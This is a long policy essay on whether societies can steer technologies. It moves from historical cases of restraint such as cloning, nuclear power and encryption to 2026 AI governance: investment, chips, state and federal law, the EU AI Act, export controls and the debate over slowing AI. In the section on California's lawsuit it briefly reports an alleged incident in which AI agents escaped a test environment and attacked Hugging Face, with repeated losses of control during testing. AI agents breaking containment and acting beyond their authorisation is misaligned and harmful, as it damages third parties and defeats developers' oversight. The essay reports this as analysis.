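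They add that AI able to replace human workers offers such an advantage, so someone will build it.

Technologies build on earlier ones, but it is less clear how often inventors duplicate each other's work. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, cites surveys of hundreds of significant new technologies, almost all of which two or more teams invented at nearly the same time. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, objects that lists of famous coincidences show only that simultaneous invention can happen, and looks for studies that count all discoveries in a field. In structural biology, where researchers register nearly every protein model before they publish it, separate teams duplicated each other's work on 2.9 percent of proteins. Disputes between rival inventors affected about 0.02 percent of American patents.

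These rates imply that if a researcher drops an idea, in many cases nobody else would publish it for at least twenty years. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is 3 percent each year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 percent. With a yearly chance of 10 percent, which Clancy uses to illustrate an important idea, it falls to about 12 percent. Important ideas attract more rivals. The most popular group of related proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical one.

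Technological determinists are probably right about major inventions but wrong about the details. British and American researchers discovered public-key cryptography separately, for example. But separate discovery requires rivals to be working on the same problem. During the First World War, when scientists on opposing sides largely stopped reading each other's journals, the subjects of their papers grew further apart every year.

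The wheel, which Barnett and colleagues include among the things that separate civilisations developed, complicates the claim about isolated societies. Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, points out that the peoples of ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but never on carts, although the Maya built paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of draught animals, but Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. Whatever the reason, the wheel was invented on both sides of the Atlantic but put to practical use on only one. A government that wants to control a technology usually cares more about its use than about its invention.

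Barnett and colleagues are right that human cloning is weak evidence of how societies handle tempting technologies. They date its feasibility to about a generation ago. Counting from the first stem cells taken from cloned human embryos, it has been feasible for only thirteen years, which makes the absence of clones even weaker evidence of self-control. But their explanation, that cloning offers no quick competitive advantage, doesn't fit the people who might want a clone. A grieving parent isn't looking for a competitive advantage and wouldn't have to wait decades for the baby.

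### Drago's reply: energy, and a claim that nothing could refute

Drago's best counterexample is energy. People noticed the harm fossil fuels did, and governments and investors paid for alternatives that could not yet compete with them. The history of solar panels supports his argument, since subsidies probably brought their price down much sooner.

This refutes the broad claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it chooses, but not the narrower claim about quick, overwhelming advantages, because solar panels offered their buyers no such advantages. Barnett and colleagues also discuss substitutes without considering how they affect promotion. Coal made it easier for Germany to give up nuclear power, but it made solar expensive to promote because households already had cheap electricity.

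Drago accuses them of switching between the two claims, and says nothing could prove them wrong because, if a society forgoes a technology, they can always say it wasn't decisive. This fairly describes how they handle cloning, since if its advantages might take centuries to appear, nobody alive today could see their view fail.

The narrow claim is testable, though, if someone decides in advance which technologies count. In the tables, only nuclear weapons and strong encryption offered a large advantage soon after a user acquired them. People developed both despite efforts to stop them, as Barnett and colleagues would predict, but these are only two cases.

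Competition between states is a plausible reason why some technologies might be inevitable. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that leaders speed up the adoption of new technology because they fear attack or coercion by countries that already have it. Yet South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure, even though both had dangerous neighbours. Even if someone was always going to build the bomb, it matters a great deal whether ten countries built it or forty.

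Some of their other examples are weaker than they look. They say American restrictions on encryption collapsed within five years. That may be true of the Clipper Chip, but export controls were already limiting encryption in the 1970s and lasted in some form until 2000. They also cite the spread of Protestantism as evidence that Catholic monarchies failed to control the printing press. But nobody in the Ottoman Empire printed books in Turkish until the 1720s, more than 250 years after Gutenberg. That is a long time, even if their standard counts it as only a delay.

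Both sides have a commercial interest in this argument. Drago notes that Mechanize is recruiting, and that engineers are more likely to join if they believe full automation will come anyway. His own company, Workshop Labs, builds AI meant to help people compete with automation, and it needs engineers to believe that full automation is not inevitable.

### Small events and social context

Another objection to determinism is that one person's decision can change history. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a warning that five American missiles were on their way, and correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have started a nuclear war. This is a good argument against fatalism, but Petrov's decision was about using weapons that already existed, so it does little to challenge the view that somebody would have invented the bomb.

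In the six cases, small events changed the outcome mainly where the two sides were already close. The Fukushima accident ended nuclear power in Germany, where a phase-out plan already existed, but not in France. A more flexible negotiator than Baruch would probably not have changed Stalin's mind. Chance plays a similar role in Arthur's model of competing technologies, where it matters most early on.

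Social context can matter just as much. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it had far larger effects in Europe, where printers needed a few dozen letters rather than thousands of characters. A determinist could reasonably count a writing system among the fixed constraints, since nobody chose one with printing in mind. Nuclear power is better evidence, because the French government chose to standardise the industry and costs rose more slowly there than in the United States.

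### What wider collections of cases found

Six cases are very few, but others have searched more widely. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, drew lessons from three AI Impacts case studies, on nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one for covid until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

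Korzekwa thinks much of the restraint came from social norms, especially when regulators could enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics would have risked its existence, not just a fine. Regulators also had more incentive to block than to approve, because people blame an official who approves something harmful but rarely one who blocks something useful.

He also argues that restricting a technology's use slows its development, because builders get less practice. In his account, nuclear plants were getting cheaper until around 1970, when regulation and protest intervened. Solar panels support the general point, but the American nuclear record supports it less well, since costs kept rising while companies were finishing dozens of plants.

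Korzekwa describes his text as "somewhat more confident than my beliefs". His main doubt is whether the people who held back would have gained much by going ahead. Earlier vaccines would have saved many lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more. The number of lives is also uncertain. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts it at 100,000 to a million for covid alone, while Korzekwa writes only of "many thousands".

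A much longer list comes from Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay he wrote for a legal website, describes dozens of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, for very different reasons:

- For centuries English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.
- Japan's rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years.
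- The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it.
- The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material.
- A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network.

Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of restraint and rated how strong the restraint was in each. He calls the ratings subjective and says many of the cases need much more analysis. That analysis could well rule some out. For example, he suggests that American drivers gave up electric cars in the early twentieth century partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but the batteries were also heavy and held little energy, which would have put drivers off anyway. Teller's bomb would have been far too powerful for any ordinary military purpose,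 so giving it up may have been a very small sacrifice.

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, asked how much protest had contributed to restraint. For each case he estimated how far protests had raised the probability of the outcome, in percentage points:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest |
|---|---|
| Cancellation of Harvard's geoengineering experiment | 30 to 60 |
| Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s | 30 to 50 |
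| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10 to 30 |
| Kazakhstan's decision to give up its nuclear weapons | 5 to 15 |
| Sweden's decision not to build any | 1 to 15 |

If the German phase-out had a 70 percent chance of happening with the protests, for instance, Harrison's estimate implies a 40 to 60 percent chance without them. The numbers are his judgements, based on two to four hours of reading per case, and he has taken part in protests against AI. His ranking of the cases is still plausible. Protest seems to have mattered most against a university team that had promised to listen, and least where national security was at stake.

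### Four conditions, tested one at a time

These collections and the six cases suggest four conditions that might make a technology easy to steer. The first is that it offers no quick and decisive advantage. This could explain why people held back cloning, nuclear power and geoengineering with fairly mild pressure but could not hold back encryption. Nuclear weapons fit this condition worst. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, but only ten countries ever built a bomb, so roughly 70 percent of the programmes stopped short of one. A decisive advantage seems to ensure that somebody will build the technology, but not that everyone who could build it will.

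An available substitute should also make a technology easier to restrain, and it did with nuclear power, research cloning and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer. Harrison notes that the chemical company DuPont supported the 1987 international agreement to cut CFC use once it realised it could sell the replacements. Reproductive cloning fits this pattern worst. It has no substitute but was still easy to restrain, probably because few people want a clone.

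Chokepoints explain most of the difference between how well nuclear weapons and encryption were controlled. But they matter only when somebody is determined to break the rules. Opponents of solar geoengineering stopped the Harvard flight without controlling the supply of sulphur or aircraft, because the researchers wanted consent.

The last condition is an organised constituency that gains from the technology and can lobby for it. Software companies helped end the export rules on encryption, while no industry lobbied to legalise cloned children. Subsidies can create such a constituency, as they did with China's solar manufacturers.

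Nuclear power in the United States fits this condition worst. In the early 1970s it had the support of the federal government, large manufacturers and dozens of power companies, but orders almost stopped within a few years. Genetically modified crops also had rich backers, and Harrison finds that European campaigners defeated them between 1996 and 1999. The backers' lobbying could not make reactors cheap or persuade Europeans to want the crops.

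None of the four conditions explains every case, but the gain to the individual user matters most. When that gain was small or slow to arrive, mild pressure was usually enough to steer the technology, whether or not there was a substitute or a chokepoint. When it was large, chokepoints mostly determined how many people got the technology. This fits Korzekwa's doubt about who would have profited, because a benefit spread across the whole world gives no individual much reason to pursue it.

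Promoting a technology is a different problem from restricting one. Solar panels needed decades of funding before they were worth buying, and several governments took turns providing it. A country that is good at enforcing bans may be bad at funding a technology for that long.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Six cases are too few to test four conditions properly. If each condition is either present or absent, there are sixteen possible combinations, and six cases cover at most six of them. The cases also influenced one another. Nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons, for example, depend on some of the same plants and treaties.

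Choosing cases for their outcome is a more serious problem. AI Impacts looked for "resisted temptations", partly by brainstorming and asking around, and Maas also looked for cases of restraint. If, to use invented figures, the public disapproved of 80 out of 100 technologies that societies gave up, disapproval would look very powerful. But if the public also disapproved of 720 out of 900 technologies that spread, the share would be 80 percent in both groups, and disapproval would have made no difference. Nobody has compiled a list of the technologies that spread to make this comparison. Barnett and colleagues have the reverse problem, since they mostly cite restrictions that failed.

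People probably underestimate how often societies restrain technologies, because weapons that were built appear in history books, while those that a committee rejected may survive only in archives. Even when historians learn of a rejected project, they may assume that it would never have worked.

Older evidence is patchier still. In *No True Scotland*, Maas describes wooden towers, 400 to 700 feet tall, that the Kushan built near modern Peshawar in the second century. Lightning eventually burned them down. He argues that historians should not exclude premodern societies from the evidence just because they left few traces or never industrialised. That seems right for questions about what people can invent, but premodern cases are less helpful for judging export controls, which depend on modern states and companies.

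Every comparison also depends on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. If few people would ever have wanted a clone, the bans achieved almost nothing, and cloning should not count as a success for restraint. If solar panels would have become cheap by 2040 without subsidies, the subsidies made that happen perhaps twenty years sooner. Reasonable people can disagree about both guesses, and which technologies count as steered depends on the guesses they make.

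## How governments, companies and the public are speeding up and slowing down AI

Solar panels needed subsidies for decades because they cost buyers more than they saved. AI companies expect to make a great deal of money and are paying for most of the construction themselves. As of December 2026, a government that wants more AI mainly has to remove obstacles, while anyone who wants less has to oppose some of the richest companies in the world.

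### Private money and chips

Early in 2026, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, forecast combined capital spending of $490 billion to $520 billion for the year, much of it on data centres and their chips. Those three, with Microsoft and Oracle, were on course by the third quarter to spend more cash than their businesses bring in, according to *AI data centers*, a collection of industry data from the research group Epoch AI. Beyond that point they have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, so the pace of AI depends partly on whether investors stay confident.

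Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, in a rush that followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The end of that rush probably explains the slower growth since better than any government restriction.

The largest single data centre has grown even faster. Analysts measure capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The largest data centre had a capacity of 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that this record has doubled about every seven months. Worldwide capacity was more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

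### Public money, land and military orders

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to offer federal land for them. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. State governments also use tax breaks to compete for data centres. Virginia's tax exemption cost the state $928 million in the 2023 budget year, according to the legislature's auditors.

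The tax breaks probably have more effect on where companies build than on how much they build. A few hundred million dollars can settle a choice between Virginia and Ohio, but it makes little difference to a company that plans to spend $200 billion in a year. Permits and power lines matter more, because a company can't run a data centre without them, however much money it has.

China's government is more directly involved. In May 2024 it set up a fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for the chip industry. In August 2025 it published a national plan, AI Plus, which aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some local governments had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. Chinese cities built up the solar industry in much the same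 way. The national government also restrains AI by requiring companies to pass a security review before they offer a chatbot to the public, but the review is largely about political content.

Military orders are another source of support. In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A large customer can also punish a company for limiting how its technology is used. Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, though it said the contract contained similar limits.

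### Washington against the states

Trump and his allies in Congress have tried since 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that passed them. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

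Colorado repealed its landmark law against "algorithmic discrimination", which its governor had doubted from the start. Sequeira reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) that a federal proposal still singled out the law in July 2026. In August, the Justice Department supported Elon Musk's xAI in a lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images of people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

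The state laws that apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, are fairly mild. California's took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Large developers must publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires companies to get permission before training or releasing a model. The fines are also tiny for companies of this size, like the $5,000 penalty in the first American cloning bill.

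Congress may replace these state laws with a national one. A House draft from June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states from regulating model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Such a law could therefore slow AI more than any state law does now, even though it would free companies from fifty sets of state rules.

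By mid-November, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported one (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and will take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

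The AI industry is spending heavily on politics, but its companies disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours stricter regulation.

### Europe's rules and their delays

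The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the broadest attempt to regulate AI. Since February 2025 it has banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Since August 2025 developers of general-purpose models have had to document how they made them. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations must normally also assess and reduce serious risks. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, and it can require them to withdraw a model from the European market.

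Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026 too. But the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, and businesses complained about the cost. The Commission proposed postponing the rules in November 2025. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to start them in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys.

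The sixteen-month delay makes it easier to use AI in Europe but hardly affects the development of frontier models, which happens mostly in the United States and China. The duties on those models have stayed on schedule. The Commission's 2021 draft of the law, written before ChatGPT existed, concentrated on particular uses of AI, so the duties on frontier models had to be added later. This is an example of the problem Collingridge described, that a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is still easy to control.

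### Data centres and their neighbours

Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American data center projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted another $98 billion in roughly the next three months. Residents complain about noise, water use and the loss of farmland.

They also complain about electricity bills. In PJM, a power market that stretches from New Jersey to Chicago, power stations receive a fee for promising to be available, and households pay for it through their bills whether or not they use AI. The fee rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to $329 for the year starting in June 2026. The market's independent monitor attributed most of the first year's increase to data centres.

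Opponents can win a local vote without stopping a project. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex the land for a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer replaced its water-cooled design with an air-cooled one and carried on outside the city limits.

Even a lasting reduction would delay AI less than one might expect, because capacity is growing so quickly. Suppose new capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and opponents stop a fifth of it everywhere. Companies would then reach any given level of construction about three months later (ln 1.25 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.24 years). If opponents stopped half, the delay would be nine months.

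The protests could matter more if they grow into a national movement, as the campaign against the reactor at Wyhl did in Germany. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a moratorium on new data centres, but Congress has not passed one.

### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

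California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He argues that the company's practices are a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the community, and that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

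Most AI laws apply when a company releases a model or somebody uses it. Bonta is challenging what OpenAI does before release, so a court order could slow development. OpenAI's defence may also help him, because if every major lab has the problem, the state has grounds to look at the others. But no judge has ruled on any of his claims yet, and such cases can take years. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, mostly over harm its chatbot allegedly did to children and vulnerable adults. Those suits give the company a reason to make its products safer but won't necessarily slow its research.

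### What the companies promise

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and its leaders argued that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors carried on. The company publishes regular risk reports and safety goals instead. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

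Each company may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, but if all of them reason this way, none will stop. They could agree to slow down together, although competitors who jointly hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to shut out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suspicion is reasonable, since a pause would benefit the companies already ahead. But without an exemption, the companies have no clearly legal way to coordinate a slowdown.

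Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

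A company that withheld a model from customers could still use it for research, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not by itself make it safe. AI researchers are debating safety while training continues, unlike the biologists who paused their gene-splicing experiments in 1974.

### Why chip controls slow China and not AI

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. It loosened the rules in January 2026, when it began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 chip case by case. An exporter must show that the computing power it sends to China will be no more than half of what it ships to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips were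 still not being shipped.

Chinese companies had other ways to get computing power. They could buy chips for their foreign subsidiaries, although the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that this has required a licence since November 2023, a requirement the government had to restate in May 2026. They could also rent computing power abroad. A company in Shanghai can log in to a data centre in Malaysia without importing any chips. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

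These controls don't reduce the number of chips in the world while demand exceeds supply. Suppose factories can make 100 chips and Chinese companies would have bought or rented 20 of them. If the controls keep those companies out, American and other buyers take the 20, and the factories still sell 100. In the longer run, chip makers might build fewer factories if they lose Chinese customers for good. But the controls also give China a reason to build its own factories, which would add to the world's supply.

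Supporters of the controls argue that a larger lead over China gives American companies time to be careful. It could, but no law requires them to use the time that way, and they are also racing one another.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI at three summits in 2026. The first, in Beijing in May, produced no signed agreement. Before the second, in Washington in September, officials held the first AI dialogue between the two governments under Trump, even though he was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and, the White House said, to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Trump said he would leave regulation "exactly where it is" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit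 Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

His position had shifted by the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, where he and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. They talked about superintelligence but didn't discuss what it means, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The American rule on remote access to chips took effect the same day.

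The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how it would work. For instance, a human who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice is involved in the decisions but has little control over them. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing.

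### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls by the Pew Research Center, Gallup and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, show that many Americans are uneasy about the technology:

| Poll of US adults | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both? | 50% more concerned, 38% equally both, 10% more excited |
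| Gallup, spring 2025 | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go as quickly as possible |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | When, if ever, should developers create AI that surpasses humans? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
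| Gallup, March 2026 | Do you favour or oppose building AI data centres in your area? | About 70% oppose |

Some of these majorities are partly due to the wording of the questions. Gallup's question about rules mentions safety and data security, which almost everybody wants, but not how much slower AI would develop. The 64 percent includes both people who would accept superhuman AI once it is safe and people who never want it. Pew's question is more neutral, and Pew also asked it in 2021, when only 37 percent were more concerned than excited.

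Public unease about AI has not yet become a strong political force. Smith notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the 2026 campaign, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, which gives the companies revenue and a reason to expand. Opposition to data centres has had more effect, probably because residents can ask a planning board to reject one but have no similar way to block a new AI model.

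### Which way the total pushes

Most of the forces that speed up AI, such as investment, chips, electricity and competition between companies and countries, act on its development. Most restrictions apply to how people use AI or where companies put data centres, so the overall push is strongly towards faster development. Governments contribute to this push, but private investment would probably keep AI growing quickly even if they withdrew their subsidies and military contracts.

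Governments have not used some of their strongest tools for slowing AI. No government requires a licence to train a frontier model, and none limits or taxes the computing power used to train one. The EU can take a model off its market but has not used that power against a frontier developer. No countries have signed a treaty to slow AI development, though campaigners have proposed several.

For now, investors could slow AI more than any regulator. Smith reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterm elections, and links the fall partly to the new Congress. Companies that spend more than they earn cannot ignore a loss of that size for long. But if investors lost confidence, construction would slow because AI looked less profitable, regardless of its dangers. The Senate's proposed power to block unsafe models, or a court order in the California case, would be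 the first American restraint on frontier AI that was designed for safety and strong enough to stop a company.

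## What the earlier cases imply for governing AI

AI gives its users large gains quickly, and in the six cases such gains made a technology hard to restrain. But only a few companies can train the most capable models, and they need thousands of advanced chips to do it. In that respect AI is more like the atomic bomb than encryption.

### The conditions applied to AI

The size of the potential gain from AI makes restraint less likely. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, talks of a potential market worth $30 trillion. That figure is a sales pitch, but even a hundredth of it would tempt companies far more than cloning ever did.

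Substitutes help in slowing AI more than one might expect. For most people who use AI today, the closest substitute for next year's model is this year's. If a law stopped companies from training new models but let them keep running the old ones, a hospital would lose nothing at first, but would lose more with each improvement it missed. But an army or a company whose rival has a better model has no such substitute.

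Few actors can advance frontier AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. By contrast, any good programmer could write an encryption program. Most frontier AI work also takes place in just two countries, the United States and China.

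The harm from AI is hard to see. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and much of the other evidence is inside the companies. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. Outsiders have no way to check the progress of an unreleased model, whereas anyone with the right instrument can measure radiation outside a nuclear plant.

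### Grace's case for slowing down

Much of the current debate goes back to *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) by Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts. She noticed that people who feared AI might kill everyone would attempt extraordinarily difficult technical work to make it safe, yet dismissed slowing it down as unrealistic.

She lists valuable technologies that people have already slowed, including cloning, nuclear power and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can be slow even when nobody restrains it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

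Some of these examples are weaker than she assumed. Few people wanted a clone, and geoengineering would mostly benefit the world as a whole. Unlike AI, penicillin was neglected. Her list does show that technologies with large benefits to society can still arrive slowly, but AI also promises large benefits to whoever builds it.

The usual objection is that if one country slows down, another will race ahead. Grace answers it with some simple games. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI, which costs 1. A player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. If anyone builds, there is also a probability *p* that the AI destroys everything, which costs each player 10. On average, your result is:

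| | The other player waits | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0 | −10 |
| You build | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |

If *p* is zero, this is an ordinary arms race, and you should build no matter what the other player does. In Grace's example, *p* is 50 percent. Building then gives you −1 if the other player waits and −6 if the other player builds, so you should do whatever you expect the other player to do. The same is true for any probability between 45 and 90 percent. Above 90 percent, you should never build.

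According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent. At that risk, the game looks like an arms race, but only because it treats the end of the world as no worse than losing to a rival. If destruction counts as a loss of 100 instead of 10, the lower threshold falls from 45 percent to about 8, so at 10 percent both players would prefer to wait, provided each trusts the other to do so. Grace says her numbers are invented, but the games show that "someone else will build it" is a good reason to race only under certain assumptions, and that being able to check on a rival can change the best choice.

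In a more detailed model, she assumes that a rival spends nothing on safety but can use half of your safety work. For some plausible numbers, your best choice is to put all your effort into safety and lose the race, because your work will make the winner's AI safer if the winner uses it.

Grace also thinks people can coordinate without a treaty, through shared information, stigma and similar laws in different countries. Human cloning is a good example, although most people gave up little by forgoing it.

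### The case against slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved partway towards Grace's position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the pause proposed by campaigners in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, responded favourably. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

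His other reason is that people would miss the benefits. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI would prevent 5 million deaths a year (an invented figure), a two-year delay would allow 10 million deaths. The delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of an accident that killed all 8 billion people by more than an eighth of a percentage point (10 million ÷ 8 billion). A twenty-year halt would have to lower it by more than 1.25 points.

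Anyone who takes a 10 percent risk seriously will find these thresholds low. But the delay has to make AI safer, and extra time alone won't do that. Deaths caused by the delay would also be hard to trace to it, just as deaths from coal smoke were hard to trace to Germany's nuclear closures, so governments might continue a halt long after it stopped being worthwhile.

The objection that restraint gives the lead to less careful developers is correct when only the careful ones hold back. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Grace replies that this puts China in a good position to propose a joint slowdown, since the United States would have little reason to refuse. A developer with a six-month lead can also use three months for extra testing and still be ahead.

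Karpf agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race and rejects the idea that AI's future is inevitable. He objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the company proposing a slowdown is winning. His objection is a good reason for legislators rather than companies to decide how fast AI develops, even if Amodei is right about the risk.

### What chips can and cannot control

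Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, depends on how many chips a developer has, how fast they are and how long they run. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second when running at low precision and half its rated speed. A developer would need about 11,600 H100s to do 10²⁶ calculations in 100 days, and the chips would cost around $360 million at 2025 prices.

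A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, using machines from a few suppliers. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers this concentration an asset that governments should protect. (He co-wrote the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, and is not the Barnett who argues that AI's future is already written.) New chip-making processes have usually taken decades to mature, so a country can't easily build its own supply in secret.

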